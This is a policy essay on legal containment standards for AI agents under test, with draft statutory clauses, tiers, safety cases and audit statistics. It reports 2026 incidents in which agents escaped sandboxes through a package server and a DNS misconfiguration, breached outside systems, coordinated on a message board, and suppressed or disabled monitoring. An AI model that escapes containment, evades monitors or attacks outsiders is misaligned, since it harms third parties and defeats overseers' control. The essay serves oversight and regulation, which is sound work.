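The exemption in the Kill Switch Act makes sense because testers deliberately try to make models conceal their abilities or resist being shut down, to find out whether they will. Without an exemption, the developer would have to report a covered incident each time the testers succeeded, and the government could respond with an emergency order. A company might therefore write easier tests, stop them early, or decide against the kind of search through old transcripts that Anthropic did voluntarily. The public would then know less about dangerous models, and regulators would receive many reports about experiments that had gone as planned.

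But this argument supports an exemption only for what testers find, not for harm to outsiders. A developer can test a model's hacking ability as harshly as it likes without the model entering an outsider's server. If the model breaks into a practice server, or finds a flaw in its sandbox and goes no further, the tester has learned something and should be free to record it. Once the model uses that flaw to attack Hugging Face, that company needs to know what happened to its systems.

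A developer that has to report escapes may still run fewer tests that could lead to one, though it could also contain them better, which is the purpose of the rule. A more serious problem is the incentive not to look for past incidents, which exists under any law whose deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. An exemption for harm to outsiders would remove that incentive but have serious drawbacks. Requiring developers to review their logs would address it more directly.

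A rule limited to incidents that affect outsiders would also miss some useful warnings. When OpenAI's agents took over the company's package server in early July, they had not reached Hugging Face, so the rule would not have required a report at that point. A legislator could require developers to record such events and show inspectors the records, without treating each event as an incident.

### A model clause

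The following clause combines these choices. It leaves open what the containment standard itself requires.

> (1) The containment standard applies to anyone who runs a listed model as an agent, either in training or in a test that involves attacking computers or uses reduced safeguards. (2) A developer that supplies a listed model for such a run must ensure that the recipient meets the standard. (3) A containment incident occurs if, during such a run, the agent tries to enter or alter an outside computer system without its owner's permission, or gives false information to an outside person. This applies even if the run was a test or the attempt failed. (4) Conduct that affects only the tester's own systems is not a containment incident. (5) A listed model is one that the regulator has listed for its ability to attack computers, or any newer model from the same developer until tests show that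 it lacks this ability.

The clause clearly applies to the first case, in which the developer's agent escaped. It applies even though the developer was running a test, and nobody has to decide whether the developer lost control or what the agent intended. Paragraph 5 covers research prototypes that the developer never plans to release, if one of the developer's earlier models is on the list.

The contractor's mistake also counts as an incident, even though the model followed its instructions, because the owner of the real website had not given permission. The contractor and the developer both have duties, so neither can assume the other has checked the connection. AISI's test would have counted too, if only because its agent gave false identities to a volunteer.

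The university has to contain its test if the open-weight model is on the list. The company that published the weights does not share this duty, since it did not supply the model for that run. This is the least comfortable result, because it places the whole burden on the organisation with the least money, and a regulator may never learn that the test took place. Exempting universities would be simpler, but the harm to the company whose server the agent entered would be the same.

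The clause depends heavily on which models the regulator lists and how quickly. If the regulator lists too many, the rule will reach ordinary security courses and hobbyists. If it is slow to list a new developer's first dangerous model, paragraph 5 will not help, because that developer has no earlier model on the list. A computing threshold could fill this gap by treating any model above 10²⁶ operations as listed until its developer has tested it.

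## Writing the containment requirement

A law must specify who has to contain a dangerous test and what containment requires. The drafter can list the required measures, state the result the tester must achieve, or require the tester to argue in writing that the run is safe. The drafter can also make any of these duties stricter as models become more dangerous. In the sample texts below, "operator" means whoever runs the test, whether a developer, a contractor or a public body.

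Most of the proposals that followed the Hugging Face breach don't address how sandboxes should be designed. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, an essay on the proposals of September 2026, points out that duties of care, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies would all leave that design untouched. Its author infers that preventing the next escape is not the main aim, but that inference is shaky, since OpenAI has published a good deal about its own containment.

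### Listing the measures

A prescriptive rule could read:

> The operator must run the agent in an environment with no live internet connection, block every other connection it has not listed and justified in advance, and record all of the agent's commands and network traffic.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has proposed something close to this. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) call for disconnected, monitored environments when a test or task is very likely to harm others. They want new legislation to deal with the risks the incidents demonstrated, and they believe long-established practices such as stronger sandboxing could have prevented the Hugging Face breach or reduced the damage. McKinney and Python (2026) repeated the point in November in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* and added that poor monitoring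 had let most of the incidents go unnoticed until long afterwards.

EFF's proposal covers tasks as well as tests, and it includes the companies that deploy agents. Its weakness is that it applies only when harm is likely. Before July, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have called harm unlikely because they believed their sandboxes were closed, and AISI had judged the risk of its open connection acceptable. A rule that applies whenever someone runs a listed model with reduced safeguards would depend less on optimistic estimates of risk.

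To comply, an engineer copies the necessary packages into the sandbox, tries to reach the internet from inside, writes down a reason for each remaining connection and stores the logs where the agent cannot alter them. An inspector can check each step. The records should also cover the environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty setup three months later could tell a customer which tests had used it. It proposes the ordinary software practice of recording which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed.

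The phrase "no live internet connection" is hard to apply when a sandbox can reach the internet only indirectly. In July, OpenAI's sandboxes connected only to its internal package server, so the company could have claimed to comply until its agents reached the internet through that server. A stricter text would also forbid connections to any machine that has its own outside connection, which would have forced OpenAI to copy the packages into the sandboxes beforehand. The company has since moved in this direction. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an OpenAI post of October 2026, describes building an "offline world" for training and evaluation.

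Logging is the least useful measure in the sample text if nobody has to read the logs. Anthropic had stored transcripts of its April intrusions but did not search them until July. The list of measures would also become outdated, and a company that had met every requirement would have no legal reason to look for weaknesses the list left out.

### Stating the result

The performance-based version would be:

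> The environment must prevent the agent from affecting any outside system. The environment must also withstand a test by independent attackers at least as capable as the model, both before the run and after any material change.

The operator gives the attackers the same starting position the agent will have. If they get out, the operator repairs the environment and has them try again. The attackers could be human specialists for weaker models, but will probably have to be other models for the strongest ones.

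OpenAI already tests its containment in roughly this way, though it runs the tests itself. It reports that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The findings in its October post include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. A company could therefore comply with a rule that only required hardened virtual machines and still have a sandbox that models can escape.

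Requiring a sandbox to be tested against an attacker as capable as the new model looks circular, because the obvious attacker is the model itself, which nobody should run in an unproven sandbox. OpenAI's training guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, offer a partial answer. Developers would attack the sandbox with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, after analysing whether that is safe. The developer can start with a weak checkpoint, fix the flaws it exposes and move on to a stronger one. This works as long as the model's ability does not jump between two checkpoints.

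An environment can also pass the test and still allow escapes. If it withstands *n* independent attempts, a standard statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence only that the chance of escape per attempt is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, the chance could still be nearly one in 1,000, and a developer that then ran 100,000 evaluations might see almost 100 escapes. At the same confidence level, ruling out events as rare as Anthropic's incidents, about one run in 23,500, would take some 70,000 attempts without an escape. The calculation also assumes that attempts do not influence one another, whereas OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on a message board. A drafter should therefore set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum effort, because otherwise a few hours of work by one consultant would count as a test.

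The rule must also say where the environment ends. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) formally defines the sandbox boundary and describes environments that combine isolation with simulation, instrumentation, supervision and evidence capture. On a description this broad, the attackers would have to test the package server and the monitoring system too. They would also have to attack the environment in which the evaluation will run, because testing a developer's own sandbox would have revealed nothing about the one at Irregular.

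Independent testers need to know how the sandbox works in order to attack it, but developers have reasons to keep that secret. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description, but he notes that more problems are found when more people examine a system. A statute could resolve most of this conflict by giving a few independent testers confidential access.

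### Approving the argument before the run

The usual instrument of a management-based rule would be a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a test, the argument would be that the run is safe for outsiders:

> The operator may start a run only after a person outside the testing team has approved a written safety case showing, with evidence, why the agent cannot harm anyone outside the test. Approval lapses if a fact the safety case relies on proves wrong.

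Before the incidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI applied this principle to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of this kind continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

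A safety case for a hacking test might start from the claim that no command from the agent can reach an outside system. Three further claims could support it: the package server is the only exit, capable attackers have failed to get through it, and a monitor would stop an agent that got through. Each claim needs evidence, such as the result of a connection check run on the morning of the test, and the reviewer looks for the claim with the weakest evidence.

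OpenAI has built software called Control Room that enforces such approvals. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room gives every research job an identification number, which the servers that run the models check before producing any output. Every job that involves an agent, including evaluations, must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, the models produce no output.

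A safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong, and the people who write it usually want the run to go ahead. For the tests at Irregular, a developer would have written that the sandbox was offline, and a reviewer might have accepted the contractor's word. AISI's argument for internet access had gone out of date.

The sentence about lapsed approval covers such cases. It would have mattered most at OpenAI on 5 July, when the company discovered that its package server had been taken over. All testing that relied on the server would have stopped until somebody explained in writing why it was safe to restart. OpenAI could have pointed to its repairs, but a good reviewer would have asked who had taken over the server.

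Full safety cases would also be slow for an evaluator that gets two or three days to prepare a test. A regulator could approve the evaluator's standard environment once, and the evaluator would then document only how each test differs from it.

### Tiers

A tiered rule decides how much of the above applies:

> The operator must apply the measures set for the run's tier. The tier rises with the model's measured ability to attack computers and with the removal of safeguards.

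The following table is one way to fill in the measures. Safeguards here means both the classifiers and the model's safety training.

| Measured ability | Safeguards in place | Safeguards reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Solves practice exercises only | Listed connections, logs | Listed connections, logs, live monitoring |
| Breaks into poorly protected systems | Listed connections, logs, live monitoring | No outside connection, direct or indirect; logs; live monitoring |
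| Finds and uses unknown flaws | No outside connection, direct or indirect; logs; live monitoring | The same, plus a test by independent attackers and an approved safety case |

The best-known template for such tiers is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, which sets out five security levels. Each level is based on the kind of attacker its defences should stop, from amateurs at the first to the most capable states at the fifth. A containment rule could use the same method, treating the model under test as the attacker. It could not reuse the levels themselves, as TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* points out, because they rate protection against the theft of weights and not whether a sandbox can contain a model.

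That column, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, recommends a newer scale made for sandboxes, which dates from March 2026 and is still under community review. The scale divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary, password handling and the audit trail, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A layer scores 1 if the program inside can ignore the restriction, and 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. A regulator could require a minimum score for each tier, which would help small evaluators choose a product. But a score for the design does not show whether someone has left a particular sandbox connected to the internet.

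OpenAI has used tiers internally since August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the strictest security for the company's Astra models and for all hacking-related work. It also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 December, OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar system for the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI left open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.

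Its preferred metric, used alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A test of hacking ability would be a more direct measure for a containment rule.

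The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found much the same gap in an earlier OpenAI proposal, which described preemption in far more detail than the threshold definitions or the bodies that would assess models. The institute concluded that policymakers would have to build most of what the scheme needed to function.

An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, proposes basing the tiers on an agent's permissions. Whether an agent can run code or reach a database is easier to observe than how intelligent it is. This approach is attractive for agents at work in a company, but less reliable in a test, where the documented permissions may be wrong. At Irregular, the agents officially had no internet access, so a tier based on their documented permissions would have been too low.

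Tiers based on ability have the same timing problem as capability thresholds. Presuming that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor solves the problem here too, unless the new model is much stronger. Developers would also have a reason to argue for the lower tier when a result was ambiguous, so the rule should place ambiguous cases in the higher tier.

### Which failures each form would have prevented

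The table applies the four sample texts to the main failures of 2026, assuming the operator had complied. The last column uses the tiers above.

| Failure | Listed measures | Tested result | Approved safety case | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: flaws in the package server | Only if the rule also bans indirect connections | Probably, though attackers can miss a flaw | Possibly, if approval had lapsed on 5 July | Probably |
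| OpenAI, 20 September: an error in the network settings | Yes, if the check covered every route | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| Irregular: sandboxes wrongly believed to be offline | Yes | Yes, if attackers tested the environment in use | Only if someone checked the claim | Yes |
| AISI: deliberate internet access | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since AISI had accepted the risk | Yes |
| Slow detection in several cases | No, because nobody has to read the logs | No, unless the result includes a time limit | Possibly | Largely |

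The listed measures are effective for the effort they take. They would have prevented the failures at Irregular and AISI, and an engineer can confirm most of them in a morning. The 20 September case shows why checking the measures matters as much as having them. The model got out through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Quickly trying to open a website from inside the sandbox might not have revealed the misconfiguration.

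Requiring a tested result adds the most in the OpenAI cases, where the barrier existed but had a flaw. But an operator cannot be as sure that it has complied, since it may not know whether the attackers in the test were as capable as the model. A safety case alone does worst in the table. It is more useful for making someone responsible for the other measures and forcing a decision after a warning.

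### Whether isolation makes tests unrealistic

Developers and security firms object that a sealed environment gives misleading results. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that for a generation, technology companies have isolated the sandboxes where they study dangerous software. After the incidents, specialists began to debate whether to connect these sandboxes to the internet. Security firms argue that measuring what a model can do requires realistic conditions, according to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026).

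The objection has some force, since an agent tested without a real attacker's tools and online services may score too low and be released with weak safeguards. But much of that realism does not require the real internet. A tester can give the agent a copy of a package registry, stored webpages, a private code-hosting site and an imitation of a company's email system. The agent can then search, download and post as it would on the real internet, and anything it attacks belongs to the tester. Staff can act as defenders or as a volunteer who reviews code.

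Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises Ava Callegari's recommendation that testers start with simulated networks and artificial targets. They would then move to closely observed environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for some actions. Callegari accepts that blocking every difficult route in advance can make a model look weaker than it is, but does not think this entitles testers to experiment on other people's systems.

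Simulated copies of websites go out of date, and no tester can reproduce the whole web. OpenAI can afford to build a convincing simulation, but a small evaluator may not be able to, so a public body might have to supply shared ones. An agent may also notice that its surroundings are artificial. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests, because a model that does may behave differently.

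A convincing imitation can also lead an agent to mistake real targets for simulated ones. Mythos 5 considered that its targets might be real, decided that they were not and carried on. Agents that usually run in simulations have good reason to assume that the next target is simulated too. More realistic simulations therefore need more checks on the barrier around them, because the agent's own caution will offer little protection if the barrier fails.

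The objection therefore supports a narrow exception for tests that can't answer their question without an outside service. It would support a broader one if testers could show how much accuracy they lose by simulating such services. A developer could run the same model on the same tasks in a simulated environment and in one with a tightly restricted connection, then publish both scores. If the scores were close, there would be little case for open connections.

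### Flaws that nobody knows about

A containment rule can address undiscovered flaws by requiring defence in depth, an approach that assumes every component has a flaw. Critics of regulation consider the Hugging Face breach a poor argument for a containment rule, because OpenAI had a barrier and its agents got through it with a zero-day, and no law can require a company to fix a flaw that nobody has discovered. This objection is fair against a rule that merely lists measures.

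OpenAI adopted this principle in August, when it designed its new network controls so that a single compromised job or supporting service would not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI says its containment now has several layers, with sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate the work from the physical computer, and outer perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

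The benefit of layers depends on how independent they are. If an agent has a one in 100 chance of defeating each of two unrelated barriers, its chance of defeating both is one in 10,000. If both barriers rely on the same server or the same administrator's password, the chance may stay close to one in 100. OpenAI's package server was a shared component, because the agents used it both to communicate and to get out. A statute that requires "multiple layers" should therefore also require that no single component's failure would open them all.

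Layers of containment reduce the chance of an escape, and monitoring limits the consequences if one occurs. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If its staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. This default matters more than the speed of the response, because the run continued after the alarm of 27 June.

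Responding within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the breach came more than a day after the first escape. It would have been too slow in Anthropic's case, where the malicious package was online for only about an hour. Some actions, such as publishing software or messaging a stranger, therefore need to be blocked in advance. According to Raj, Control Room can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds once OpenAI decides to stop a job, so most of the delay comes from people deciding. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that the system pause the affected run automatically, which would remove much of that delay.

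A stop command can also fail. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* proposes a drill for network operators that would also suit test environments. Someone withdraws an agent's permission halfway through a harmless task, then checks independently that queued actions and delegated tasks have stopped and that passwords no longer work.

OpenAI estimates that live monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, although the figure varies widely. That is a considerable expense for a developer that runs evaluations many thousands of times. It would be hard to justify for models that can solve only practice exercises, which is one reason to require live monitoring only in the higher tiers.

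Even with all these controls, an agent may find two flaws at once and act before anyone stops it. The unknown-flaw objection is correct that a rule cannot guarantee zero escapes, but it does not show that a rule would be useless. In 2026, most of the intrusions into outside systems needed no unknown flaw, and the one that did need one lasted for days.

### Who writes the technical detail

Congress is badly placed to decide how many attempts a sandbox must withstand. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, is the natural choice to set such figures. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in September, would give NIST a related task.

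The NIST standards would explain how organisations can inventory every agent on their systems, verify who built and runs each one, monitor agents in real time and withdraw their access at any moment, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs and that NIST would have a year to write them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press federal contractors to meet them.

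The sponsors cite the Hugging Face incident, but the bill is mainly about agents working in offices and agencies. Its summary doesn't specifically address isolating a model during testing. Real-time monitoring and the power to cut off an agent would also be useful in a sandbox, and an inventory of permitted agents might help a company like Hugging Face notice an unauthorized one. None of these measures would have closed the connection at Irregular. One more sentence in the bill could direct NIST to write a standard for test environments as well, and a separate law could make that standard binding.

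Existing federal guidance offers little help in writing a containment requirement. In August, a commentary in CyberScoop criticised CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, for still not finishing its security standards for agents, and argued that Congress should wait for them before legislating. NIST published design tenets for agents on 27 October, but as Tsipursky describes them, they concern an agent's identity and authorisation, which matter more for connecting an agent to a company's network than for keeping an agent under test off other people's networks.

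Waiting for a complete standard would leave the present gap open for at least another year. Congress could write a short list of default measures into the statute and let NIST replace it later, much as the Select Agent regulations leave engineering detail to a manual.

### A draft standard

The text below could serve as that default. It combines the listed measures with a duty to test them, and requires the expensive steps only for the most dangerous runs.

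> (a) The agent must have no direct or indirect connection to any outside system. The operator must verify this from inside the environment before each run. (b) If a test cannot serve its purpose without an outside connection, the operator may allow the agent to read from listed destinations. The agent may change something there, or contact a person, only with the consent of those affected. (c) The operator must monitor the run as it happens and keep records that the agent cannot alter. If the operator cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, it must pause the run. (d) After an escape, or any sign that the agent has defeated a barrier, the operator may resume only after a person outside the testing team has approved a written explanation of the cause and the repair. (e) If the model can find and exploit unknown flaws and its safeguards are reduced, at least two independent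 barriers must contain it, independent attackers at least as capable as the model must have tested those barriers, and the operator must have an approved safety case. (f) NIST must review these requirements every year and may replace them with others that protect outsiders at least as well.

Paragraph (a) would have prevented the failures at Irregular at almost no cost. Under (b), AISI could still have let its agents read public documentation, but not send code to a volunteer who had not agreed to take part. Paragraph (d) would have applied to OpenAI on 5 July, before anyone outside the company was harmed.

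A university that tests a moderately capable model would have to follow paragraphs (a) to (d), which requires some staff time and a monitoring tool. Paragraph (e) is the most demanding and the least proven. It depends on finding attackers that are independent of the developer and as capable as its newest model. At present, the most likely candidates are models built by a competitor.

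## Checking that developers comply

A developer that intends to follow the whole draft standard above could still leave a connection open by mistake, and nobody outside the company would know. Dangerous tests run on private computers and often involve models the public has never seen, so a regulator needs some way to find out what happens during them.

California's SB 53 provides few ways to check that developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, according to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

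California's Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company in November. His complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This count comes from the company's own reports and doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. The complaint also states that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

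In their Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues call the intended arrangement "trust but verify", with government bodies checking what companies claim about their own risk management. They conclude that California still has to strengthen the system of evaluation and assessment that would do this checking.

### Documents, inspections and attack tests

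The easiest first step is for a regulator to request documents, such as the safety case, the list of permitted connections and the contract that makes someone responsible for isolation. A careful reader can find weak arguments in them without inspecting the developer's systems. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey behind it had problems with sample size and framing.

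The European Commission can compel companies to hand over such documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request information from providers of general-purpose models, and it could ask how they secure their tests. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. But a provider can report only what it knows, and before July an honest developer would have mistakenly told the Commission that its tests at Irregular were offline.

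An inspector who logs in to the test environment can compare its actual settings with the written list of connections and try to reach the internet by several routes. At Irregular, this would probably have exposed the open connection within minutes. But the result holds only for that environment on that day, and correct settings don't rule out a flaw in permitted software. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, connected to the package server by design, so an inspector reading the settings would have seen nothing wrong.

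Finding that kind of flaw usually requires attacking the system. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. Such exercises are slow, and a sandbox that withstands one may fail after the next software update. Similarly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that the results of model evaluations mean much outside the settings tested.

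Of these sources, only logs show what happened when no inspector was present. A program can check every address the agents contacted against the permitted list, which is much faster than reading transcripts and can cover all runs instead of a sample. Developers would have to keep the logs long enough, since a company that deleted them after a month could not have found in July what its models did in April.

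The agents must also not be able to reach the logs. According to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Network equipment outside the sandbox should therefore keep its own record of traffic, which an inspector can compare with the logs from inside.

### What a yearly sample can miss

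The real rate of faults is unknown, but suppose that 2% of a developer's test configurations have one, such as an open connection. If an auditor checks *n* configurations at random, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. With 30 checks this is about 45%, and the auditor needs about 149 checks to reach 95%.

A clean result is weak evidence too. If an auditor checks 30 configurations and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten is faulty. Finding one fault also does not remove the others. If a developer uses 1,000 configurations in a year and 20 are faulty, an auditor who checks 149 will on average find about three and miss the other 17.

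Many test environments also no longer exist when a yearly auditor arrives, because Irregular often has two or three days to prepare a test. If a faulty environment is in use for three days, a one-day visit on a random date has less than a 1% chance of falling on one of those days. The auditor has to rely on records for the rest of the year.

An automated check avoids both problems. Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox tries every known route out and blocks the run if one works. Checking all 1,000 configurations costs little more than writing and maintaining the program. But if the programmers forgot a route, such as DNS, the check misses it in every configuration.

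The yearly auditor's time is therefore better spent testing the check. The auditor can plant faults of different kinds without telling the engineers and see whether the program stops the runs. If it catches all of 30 planted faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten faults of those kinds. The auditor can also compare the list of runs with the list of checks to see whether anyone switched the program off to save time.

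Some federal proposals combine continuous and periodic checks. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework under which NIST would set standards that address several issues, including agents "escaping secure testing environments". The government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers meet the standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework has no legislative text yet.

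### Auditors in state and federal law

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois has no standard for test environments, so the auditor can probably check a sandbox only against the commitments in the company's own framework, and would have little to check if the company had committed to little.

California has begun by regulating AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. On 18 November he released recommendations that would require independent testing and verification against state baseline standards throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens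 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If the state adopts the recommendations, auditors could examine tests of models that never reach the market.

According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a redacted version of the report. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, which would suit it to inspecting logs. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

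The organisation would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An agent that opens a stranger's database falls far short of a catastrophe as the bill defines it, so a developer could pass with a sandbox that doesn't prevent this. The bill does give the responsible official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and these could include containment. But the summary calls this rulemaking power "narrow", so an explicit containment requirement in the statute would be safer.

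### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its staff and systems. They can learn things that don't appear in any document, for example that on-call staff told responders to let a suspicious run continue. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising to do the same.

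Anthropic first named Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It may ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may explain publicly what kind of material it removed.

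OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. The blogger thezvi compares all four with Altman's pledge in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
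|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices, risk management | No veto on publication; narrow grounds for redaction |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
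| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of the company's alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say OpenAI has not delivered it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other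 employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

None of the four OpenAI assessments is meant to establish whether the company's sandboxes are closed, which would concern a regulator focused on containment. thezvi observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, would come closer, but OpenAI and METR have not agreed on its scope. The limit on Transluce's publications also matters, because the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal model.

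METR's position at Anthropic is much stronger, but the team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. His criticism is fair if the public takes METR's presence as proof that everything is in order, but it is weaker if automated checks cover the routine work and METR's staff follow up on anything unusual.

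### Employees who speak up

A whistleblower can reveal what a company has left out of its documents or which alarms it has ignored. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists new whistleblower protections for employees of AI developers among SB 53's main provisions. But employees can report only problems they have noticed. Employees at OpenAI could probably have reported the warnings there, whereas no one at Anthropic seems to have known in April that its tests had reached real companies.

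Embedded evaluation also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, but that uncertainty may be enough to keep an engineer from telling an assessor about a faulty sandbox. A statute could reduce this doubt by protecting employees who give safety information to a licensed evaluator, as it would protect those who go to the regulator.

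### Who pays, who is qualified and what stays secret

Most evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the auditor laws, sees a possible conflict of interest in their contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic, for example, will pay the evaluator Faculty for its work, and the two already run a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

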